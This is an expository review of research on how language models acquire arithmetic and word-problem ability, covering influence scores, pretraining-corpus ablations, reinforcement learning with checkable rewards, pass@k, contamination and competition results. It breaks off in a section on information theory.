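The gradient ∇L gives how fast the document's loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss rises when the parameters move away from their best values. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H keeps the shift small in directions that would make the model worse on the rest of the corpus.

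The last step converts a change in the parameters into a change in the answer. If f is the log-probability that the model gives to its answer, the influence of document x is

I(x) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. Let the corpus be the numbers 4, 5 and 9, and let the loss on each be half the squared difference between it and θ. The best θ is the mean, 6. The gradient for the 9 is 6 − 9 = −3 and H is 1, so θ changes at a rate of 3 per unit of ε. Removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3, which gives a predicted change of −1 and a new θ of 5. The correct new θ is 4.5, the mean of 4 and 5. The predicted change has the right sign but is too small, because removing a third of the corpus is not a small change. For one page among millions, this particular error is negligible.

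Other errors come from approximating the Hessian, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, far too many to compute. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation that treats the network's layers as independent and leaves out the parameters of the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. To check the method, they deleted high-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they deleted the same number of documents at random. This result is reassuring, but a fine-tuning set is much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

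### Forty calculations and forty facts

Ruis and colleagues studied two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking the whole corpus for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens).

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model worked out expressions like (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps. The researchers chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

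A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others too, and the same was true, less strongly, of the other calculations. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern. A page that helps with the height of Everest, for example, doesn't help with the year a library opened. To check whether the mathematical questions were correlated only because they looked alike, Ruis and colleagues added control questions with similar wording that needed no calculation. These mostly showed no correlation, although some of the correlation among the mathematical questions did seem to come from how the models laid out their steps.

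The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found two answers with the smaller model and none with the larger one, even though they counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents.

The missing answers are weaker evidence than they seem. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample for answers to the 20 arithmetic questions, they found a full answer to only one, so there may have been few to rank. For 13 of the questions, they did find individual steps that were not in the top 500. But a line like "7 − 4 = 3" has almost no gradient if the model already predicts the 3, and a document with almost no gradient gets almost no influence. A model could have learned this subtraction from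 thousands of such lines without any of them ranking high.

The documents that did rank high are more convincing evidence. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 out of 5 million documents included one showing how to calculate a slope. One was a JavaScript function that subtracts the coordinates and divides. Another was a multiple-choice question with the general formula as its answer. Neither contains the numbers in any of the questions, so the useful information in them is the procedure.

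Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead rely on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this unlikely for calculations as simple as subtracting and multiplying small numbers, which seems right. A more important limit here is that none of the questions was a word problem, and each one already specified the calculation. The results are therefore evidence about how a model learns to work out 4 × 15, but much weaker evidence about how it learns that trays of rolls call for multiplication. The models had also had some fine-tuning before they wrote their answers, which the influence scores don't account for.

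### Numbers that appear often

An earlier result seems to point the other way. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, questions like "What is 24 times 18?" Its corpus is public, so they could count how often each number appears there. They then compared accuracy on the most and least frequent numbers:

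gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, it got 88.2% right, and the gap was 16.8 points. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points, although even the rarer numbers in the test appear millions of times in the corpus.

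They make no causal claim. The first number in each question was below 100, and the most common of these must include 1, 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. Some of the gap would therefore probably remain if all numbers were equally common. Ease of multiplication is a weaker explanation for the results with 23 and 24.

In one of their tasks, GPT-J was no less accurate on rare numbers than on common ones. The task was to convert decades into years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, and GPT-J got 99.6% right with eight examples. So the effect of number frequency can disappear once a model has mastered a simple enough procedure.

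Razeghi's result is compatible with that of Ruis and colleagues, because multiplying two-digit numbers takes both a method and a supply of smaller facts. GPT-J had to give the product without writing any steps, so having seen that product before would have helped. The Command R models wrote out their steps, mostly with small numbers. A model could learn from thousands of varied pages that multiplying the number of containers by the number of items in each gives the total, and still be more reliable at 4 × 15 than at 7 × 23. Ruis and colleagues say they do not deny that models depend on the statistics of their corpus.

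The frequency effect is evidence against the idea that GPT-J had learned a fully general way to multiply, and critics often cite it against models like GPT-J. It also adds to the evidence that whatever GPT-J could do came from its corpus.

### Training without the mathematics

Influence scores are a poor guide to the effect of removing a thousand similar pages together, since each page might be unimportant only because the other 999 are there. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, removed whole categories of text instead. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens in seven parts: web pages, code, text that mixes code with prose, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. They trained models with and without the mathematics part, replacing the missing mathematics with more text from the other parts to keep the amount of training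 the same.

| Model | GSM8K, full corpus | GSM8K, without mathematics | MATH-500, full corpus | MATH-500, without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6% | 25.3% | 26.4% | 7.0% |
| 16 experts | 46.4% | 22.3% | 24.0% | 8.8% |
| 5 billion parameters | 64.6% | 44.3% | 38.0% | 11.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | 27.0% | 11.0% | 22.8% | 3.0% |

The first two models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

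All four models' scores fell a great deal, which is some of the best evidence that the ability comes from the corpus. But the models kept 41% to 69% of their GSM8K scores and only 13% to 37% of their MATH-500 scores. Extra mathematical text also improved the largest Minerva model's MATH score far more than its GSM8K score. Grade-school word problems apparently depend less on specialised text.

The remaining 25.3% may still have come from text containing mathematics, because removing the mathematics part left some mathematics in the other parts. Ordinary web pages and books contain prices, recipes and homework questions, and the part that mixes code with prose includes worked problems in mathematics and finance.

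The drop is also hard to interpret because the mathematics part combined research papers and educational websites with synthetic data, which the researchers had generated to cover core concepts and patterns of proof. They did not test the two kinds of text separately. The experiment therefore shows that something in the mathematics part accounted for 29 points of the first model's GSM8K score, but not how much of that was due to text that people had written and posted online.

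The models were also trained on far less than the whole corpus. The training run that Zhao and colleagues describe had 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences each, or about 49 million sequences. Covering the corpus's 10 trillion tokens would have required sequences of about 200,000 tokens each. With more training, the models trained without the mathematics part might have learned more arithmetic from the rest of the corpus.

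Removing code had the opposite effect. All four models did better on MATH-500 without it, and the first improved from 26.4% to 33.6%. This is surprising, because Ruis and colleagues had found plenty of code among their most influential documents. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common there as in the whole corpus. However, Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs and kept text in which someone explains code or uses it to solve a problem, as people do on StackExchange. They think this mixed text accounts for much of the benefit others have attributed to code. Ruis and colleagues also found that code was overrepresented among the documents that made correct steps less likely, so code's high ranking did not mean that it helped on balance.

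A group at Meta ran a similar experiment with a different measure. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, trained small models on seven collections of text, leaving out one at a time, and measured the change in loss on selected mathematical, programming and general texts:

effect of a collection = loss without it − loss with it

Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, reduced performance the most in all three areas, including mathematics. Leaving out the mathematical collections mainly reduced performance in mathematics. StarCoder, a collection of code, helped with mathematics as well as programming, contrary to what one would expect from the experiment with the 10-trillion-token corpus.

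I would not draw strong conclusions from the result for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers chose their test texts partly with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, a program that scores pages for educational value, so the tests probably resemble that collection. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so a model that gets better at predicting the English around a calculation will have a lower loss on mathematical text even if it gets no better at the calculation.

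### Two hundred two-step problems

With a small enough model, researchers can control everything it reads. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on equal amounts of filtered web text and artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four forms. For a problem that starts with 17, multiplies by 2 and adds 6, they look roughly like this:

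| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | The problem in a fixed notation, followed by each step: 34, then 40 |
| Verbal procedures | The same steps as short English sentences, such as "Multiply by 2 to get 34" |
| Code traces | A short program that assigns 17, then 34, then 40 |
| Primitive facts | Separate sums with other numbers, such as 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418 |

The training text included problems that require multiplying and then adding, but none that require adding and then multiplying. The test had 200 problems of this second kind. In one, the model must add 45 to 7 and multiply the sum by 3 to get 156. The larger model solved all 200 after a third of its training. Models of both sizes trained only on web text solved none.

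That zero is weak evidence about web text in general, because these models have about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3 and the larger one read only a billion tokens of web text. Even the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was poor at two-digit sums. The zero does show that the web text wasn't supplying the answers, so the mixed models' skill must have come from the arithmetic.

To find out which form of arithmetic mattered, Lee and colleagues went back to the point where the larger model could solve 17 of the 200 problems. They continued training it with one kind of text removed, and compared the results with removing the same amount of text at random. Each figure is an average over three runs:

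| Text removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 |
| Random text | 148 |
| Some of the web text | 163 |

Without worked examples, the model stopped learning and lost the little it had learned. The verbal procedures and code traces did not make up for their absence, though they contained the same kinds of two-step calculation. But the worked examples were the only text in the same notation as the test, so the model may have needed them to learn how to combine steps, or just to learn how to read the question and set out an answer.

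Other tests suggest that notation mattered a great deal. Models trained on the arithmetic solved up to 99% of a set of problems written in symbols or in the wording of the verbal procedures, but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. Half a corpus of arithmetic and a modest amount of web text were evidently not enough for them to learn to turn a story problem into a calculation.

### Checking the estimates against retraining

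Lee and colleagues' main aim was to test attribution methods, which estimate how much each piece of training text contributed. They used one called MAGIC, which works backwards through every update in a training run to calculate how the final loss depends on each block of text. It does not approximate the Hessian, and in principle its result is exact for very small changes in a block's weight.

MAGIC failed over a full training run. The quantity it carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by more than 10⁵², and 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but these hardly predicted what happened when the researchers removed text and trained again. The rank correlation between prediction and result was about 0.2, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Over stretches of 100 steps, the larger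 model's scores did much better, with typical correlations between 0.86 and 0.99.

A simpler method, which compares gradients at a single point in training, also did little better than chance. Its rankings still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful text and web pages among the most harmful. A list of plausible documents is therefore not enough to show that an attribution method works. This is a reason for caution about the slope pages that Ruis and colleagues found, although their method is more sophisticated and Lee and colleagues did not test it.

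When Lee and colleagues changed the optimizer or the batch size, the rankings of individual blocks also changed almost completely, while the ranking of the four forms of arithmetic stayed much the same. If larger models behave similarly, it makes little sense to trace a model's ability to multiply trays by rolls to a particular page, because another run on the same corpus might have relied on different pages. Tracing it to a kind of page still makes sense, and the main conclusions of Ruis and colleagues are about kinds of pages.

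Worked examples and primitive facts were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Code followed this pattern in the Command R rankings. A high influence score in either direction means that the model is sensitive to a kind of text, but only removing that text can show whether it helps overall.

### Choosing the right pages

If particular kinds of text teach mathematics, training on more of that text should produce better models for the same amount of training. Minerva's developers had kept their collection of mathematical web pages private. In *OpenWebMath*, Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) published a comparable collection of 14.7 billion tokens. They selected mathematical content from a public crawl of the web and kept the formulas intact.

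In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used OpenWebMath to find more mathematical pages. They trained a simple classifier to tell OpenWebMath pages from other web pages and ran it over a much larger crawl. Then they looked for websites where the classifier had picked out many pages and labelled the mathematical sections by hand. They added the pages the classifier had missed to its training examples and repeated the search. After four rounds they had 120 billion tokens.

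DeepSeekMath compared its new collection of mathematical web pages with earlier collections by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens from each. The model scored 2.9% on GSM8K with no mathematical training, 11.5% with OpenWebMath and 23.8% with the new collection. Repetition may explain part of the difference, since the OpenWebMath model was trained on the same pages about ten times. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the new collection, along with code and other text, scored 64.2%. The largest Minerva model, which has 77 times as many parameters, scored lower with a single attempt.

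More recently, researchers have selected text by its form as well as its subject. Zhao, Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise code and used it to select mathematical texts laid out like code, such as solutions with numbered steps and separate cases. They replaced some of their ordinary mathematical text with these, keeping the total amount of mathematical text the same. The model's score on the competition problems in MATH rose by 23% of its previous value, but its score on the everyday word problems in GSM8K fell by 6%.

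Zhao, Chang and colleagues used influence scores to decide how much of each collection to include. They trained a 950-million-parameter model on 4.2 trillion tokens, 11.7% as many as Alibaba's Qwen3, and it matched or beat the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 on several reasoning tests. Both models also had later training, so the choice of pretraining text can't fully explain the result.

### Reading only old books

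All these corpora come from the modern web, which is full of homework sites and test problems. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computation.

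The twin did better on average, especially on knowledge questions, but the two models did about equally well on numeracy tests. Levine and colleagues give few details about those tests, and neither model seems to have scored much above 60%. Still, talkie was at a considerable disadvantage because its text came from scans. In the researchers' experiments, models trained on conventionally scanned text got only 30% as much out of the same computation as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%.

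Some modern text did get into talkie's training data, since the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The leak seems small, however. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conversational version of talkie gave a correct account, including the year, of 34.5% of the historical events tested from 1930 or earlier, and of essentially none of the later ones. The training data is therefore very unlikely to include a copy of GSM8K, and a few modern pages could hardly account for talkie's numeracy.

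The more likely source is arithmetic in old texts. Schoolbooks from before 1931 are full of word problems about grain, cloth and wages, and newspapers and court decisions contain plenty of sums. Talkie therefore suggests that basic numeracy does not depend on anything peculiar to the web, but it is not an example of a model learning arithmetic from text that contains none.

### Learning zero without numerals

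Text with no sums in it may still make arithmetic easier to learn. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested this in *Nothing from Something* with a model the size of GPT-2. They removed mathematical symbols and nearly all numerals from web text, turning most numbers into words, and pretrained the model on what was left. Then they trained it on 10,000 short additions and subtractions such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of these problems contained the number zero or had it as the answer, though 0 could be the last digit of an answer such as 10.

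The test problems, such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0, all involved zero. The model failed to generalise to them, as did a model with no pretraining. Two open billion-parameter models did no better. Leaving out other digits caused less difficulty, especially digits in the middle of the range.

Pretraining helped once the researchers added some problems with zero to the training set. After training on 64 of them, the pretrained model solved more than 60% of the test problems. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer of them than the model without pretraining to reach the same accuracy.

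Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that language helps a model learn new mathematical concepts. The model may, for instance, have learned something useful from words like "nothing" and "none". The filtered text also still contained number words, and therefore some information about numbers. Alternatively, pretraining on almost any structured text might make a network better at learning. Lee and colleagues did find that the choice of text matters. After identical training in arithmetic, a small model pretrained on code solved 130 of their 200 problems, while one pretrained on web text solved 26.

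In both experiments, the earlier text affected how much a model learned from later training. When a model learns to solve word problems from a few thousand worked solutions, part of its success may therefore come from earlier pages that contain no worked solutions.

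## What later training and longer computation add

The models with today's best results have learned from much more than web pages. After pretraining, developers train them by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and programs or other models generate some of their training text. They may also write thousands of tokens before they answer. When such a model solves the baker problem, web text is only one possible source of the ability. How much of the ability comes from web text depends largely on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model something new or makes it more reliable at what it could already do some of the time.

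### One update on the baker problem

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs problems with known answers, but not worked solutions. Suppose the model writes four solutions to the baker problem. The first gets 20. The second leaves out the 3 rolls given away and gets 23, and the third adds them instead of subtracting them and gets 26. The fourth has the right steps but works out 60 − 40 as 30. A program compares each final answer with the correct answer, 20, and gives the first solution a reward of 1 and the others 0.

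GRPO, a popular method from the DeepSeekMath paper, then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right solution has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training changes the parameters so that the tokens of the right solution become a little more likely and those of the wrong ones a little less likely.

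*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified update that multiplies each choice's probability by e^(step size × advantage) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model could write only these four solutions, each with a probability of 25%, a step size of 0.1 would raise the right one to about 29.6% and lower each wrong one to about 23.5%. After many such updates, the model would nearly always get 20, although nobody had shown it how.

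If all four solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts at a time will get all eight wrong 99.2% of the time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. This is the main reason to suspect that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what pretraining supplied.

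### Many attempts at the same problem

Ordinary scores can't settle the matter. If a model's accuracy on the baker problem rises from 25% to 95%, it may have learned a new method, or it may just have stopped forgetting the 3 rolls. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

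pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. In practice, researchers record n attempts, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that k of the attempts, chosen at random, include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 2 right answers in 10 attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

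Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves the baker problem in 20% of its attempts and a harder problem in 2%. After training, it solves the baker problem in 90% of its attempts but never solves the harder one. Its average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on other problems from that set and on MATH-500:

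| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the same base model solved 23 at least once. A version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to produce right solutions it could already find, but gives it no new ones.

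With hundreds of attempts, some right answers will be lucky. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. But one of the AIME solutions they print as correct uses the right method and reaches the right answer only because two mistakes cancel out. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 people own all four of certain items. One step is to subtract 905 from 2,024, which gives 1,119. Qwen2.5-7B subtracted 805 from 1,924 instead. Both numbers were too small by 100, so it still got 1,119 and the right final answer, 73.

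The base model's advantage is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. After 150 training steps, the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. Of the six training methods compared, one beat the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems, by about half a point. Trained models fell behind most clearly after longer training. Still, the base model can solve about as many problems as the trained model when given more attempts, which is enough to support crediting pretraining.

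### Rewards from a coin toss

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, the rewards may not have to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with the mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding right answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding solutions at random, regardless of whether they were correct, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points.

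Their explanation involves GRPO's limit on each update. In a typical setting, the method stops raising a token's probability once it has increased by 20% of its current value. This limit restricts less likely tokens but never affects one with a probability of 85%, because 20% more would be 102%. Random rewards therefore tend on balance to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as program code that it doesn't run, and random rewards increased the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%. Models without such a useful habit, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing.

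*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler reason to distrust the result. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. When the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B was given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems word for word, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems on a test published after Qwen2.5.

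Wu and colleagues tested random rewards without contamination by writing a program that generates arithmetic expressions of any length from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with 5 and 10 steps. Accurate rewards steadily improved the model until it did better than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined the model's performance.

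So contamination probably explains much of the surprising gain on MATH. Format seems to explain some of the rest. The untrained Qwen model did much worse on MATH-500 when its input was laid out as a chat, and part of the apparent learning was only adaptation to that layout.

Contamination also weakens the evidence from pass@256. Given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest for 21.2% of them, so it may have recalled some of its right answers. But Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, which shows far less sign of having memorised MATH.

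The test on generated expressions has its own limits. The expressions have no story, so a model doesn't have to work out which calculation to do. Many answers are long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so Wu and colleagues gave partial rewards for close answers. These rewards carry more information than the usual right-or-wrong rewards.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation either, because Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in Llama models too. They calculate that the limit on updates is too weak to cause these gains, and suggest instead that a strong model writes few wrong solutions for random rewards to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, leaves the question open, partly because the experiments used different prompts and settings.

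### The same training after more or less pretraining

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what pretraining contributes, using published copies of OLMo 2 saved at many points during its training. They gave each copy the same reinforcement learning on newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, training with accurate rewards raised the model's score by only 0.4 percentage points on average. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model started at only 2.5%, but the same training raised its score by an average of 79.5 points. The network's design, the problems and the rewards were the same, so the extra pretraining must account for the difference. Yet someone who had tested the copy with more pretraining before it was trained further would have concluded that it had learned almost nothing about word problems.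 Two other copies both started at 3.5%, but in their best runs one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

Random rewards added only 4.3 points on average at the end of pretraining. The developers then trained the model on a smaller collection of selected text, which included material aimed at particular tasks. After 5 billion tokens of this text, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, though half of the eight runs accounted for most of the gain. The effect was unstable, and at other points in this stage the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to gains smaller than 26.8.

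In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Neither the random tokens nor the random rewards could have taught the model any mathematics, so it must already have had most of what it needed to solve the problems. Mao and colleagues allow that the change may be shallow, for example that the model learned to produce its answers more consistently.

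### Longer problems from shorter ones

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can add new abilities. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, mention ProRL, a project that improved models on artificial reasoning tasks where the base models did badly. To find out why results differ, they built a setting in which they controlled all the training text. (Neither the Zhang of GSM1k nor the Yue of the pass@k experiments took part.)

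Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, set in places such as zoos and schools. Each problem took between 2 and 10 operations. A solution counted as right only if every step was right, which rules out lucky answers.

On new problems of the same length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as one would expect from the results with Qwen. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 both on these problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not have this effect. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because pretraining had already covered the kind of problem they tested well.

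In a second experiment, the pretraining text included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as a bakery. Reinforcement learning then used problems from both settings. The model learned to solve bakery problems with as many as 20 operations when the short bakery problems made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not when they made up 0.1% or were missing.

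This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can combine skills into something the base model could not do, provided that the model learned those skills in pretraining. The 1% threshold probably means little outside this experiment, because 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens of very simple problems, and the model had no other text from which to learn about bakeries.

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems before starting reinforcement learning. The model had either failed these problems in 256 attempts or solved them only after many. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, across five models. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. These models did gain new abilities, but the teacher's solutions were an additional source of information.

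### Training text that models write

Text from a teacher model is one form of synthetic data, training text that a program or a model has generated. A program can fill the baker's story with new numbers and calculate the answers. A model can write new stories, or long solutions for a smaller model to learn from. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested, unlike the models they studied after reinforcement learning.

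Synthetic data complicates even the evidence from base models. According to its technical report on Qwen2.5, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to generate mathematical text for pretraining. So when a Qwen2.5 base model solves a word problem, it may be drawing on what it learned from an earlier model's output. That earlier model had learned from both web text and its own later training, and the contributions of the two are hard to separate.

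Microsoft avoided this difficulty with a model it released in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes pretraining on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, books, papers, code and other text by people. The developers used no text from language models in pretraining, tried to remove any that had got into their sources, and filtered out common test sets. They then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more weight on mathematics, science and code, and finally used reinforcement learning. Before the reinforcement learning, the model had seen no examples of the long chains of thought that reasoning models write. The final model solved 97.0% of the 2025 AIME and 94.5% of the 2026 examination.

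A model can evidently become very good at competition mathematics without copying from a stronger one. Some text written by other models probably got into the training data, but surely not enough to explain these scores. The result still doesn't show how much internet text contributed, because the corpus included licensed material and the final scores came after thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

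Julian Minder describes a much smaller open model, with 973 million parameters, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. After pretraining, it was fine-tuned on about 790,000 conversations, which included the GSM8K training problems four times over. It then solved 1.74% of the GSM8K test problems. Reinforcement learning on the same training problems raised this to 16.83%.

The model made about 120,000 attempts in this stage and was told only whether each one was right or wrong. All this feedback would fit into 15 kilobytes. It can't have taught the model arithmetic, so the model must have been making better use of what it had learned from the conversations and the pretraining text. There was only one such run, but a sister model with altered pretraining text reached 13.65%, which suggests that the gain wasn't due to chance.

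Yet the trained model failed at plain sums. Its reply to 23 plus 58 was that the two numbers together equal 58. GSM8K's worked solutions mark calculations for a calculator to do, so the model may have learned to set up a calculation in that format without learning to do it. Two printed replies are weak evidence about its arithmetic in general, but they show that a model can score better on word problems without getting better at arithmetic.

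### Problems with no published answer

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models had to write full proofs, and the problems were new that month, so the answers could not have been in a training corpus.

Scores have since risen sharply on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

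Models have also solved problems that no person had. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, only a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Most of the AI results therefore did not come from searching through huge numbers of cases for a counterexample.

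The systems undoubtedly solve open problems, and their solutions were new, but it is much harder to establish here than for the baker problem that the ability came from the corpus. Google DeepMind credits its olympiad result to new reinforcement learning techniques and a method of exploring many solutions in parallel. It also mentions a collection of good solutions to other problems and general advice on approaching olympiad questions. The gold medal is therefore a result for the whole system, including these additions.

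Extra computation helps most when something can check the results. If a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, a program that checks proofs can find it and discard the rest, but the model is useless to someone who can't tell which proof is valid. In effect, the checker turns a high pass@k into a high score. A longer chain of thought can have some of the same effect if the model detects its own mistakes and tries again.

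In principle, researchers could measure the contribution of pretraining by giving the base model the same problems and counting how many attempts it needs. A hard proof might require too many attempts for anyone to run the test. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of attempts, even tokens chosen at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Saying that a base model "already had" a solution is therefore meaningful only if the model can produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

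School word problems pass that test easily, since PaLM solved more than half of GSM8K with one attempt per problem and no reinforcement learning. There seems to be no comparable result from a base model on the open problems of 2026.

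## How to tell whether a representation contains what a task needs

Test scores and retraining experiments show only how a network behaves. Researchers can also examine the representation that each layer computes from a story such as the baker's, and check whether it separates the oven temperature from the numbers needed for the answer. They first need to decide what it means for a representation to contain something, because by the standard measure of information, almost every layer contains the answer 20, even in a network that has learned nothing.

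### The text already has the answer

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a researcher collects many word problems, marks one number in each, and asks whether the answer depends on it. In the baker problem, the marked number is 220 and the right label is "not needed". The uncertainty about the label Y, or its entropy, is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y)

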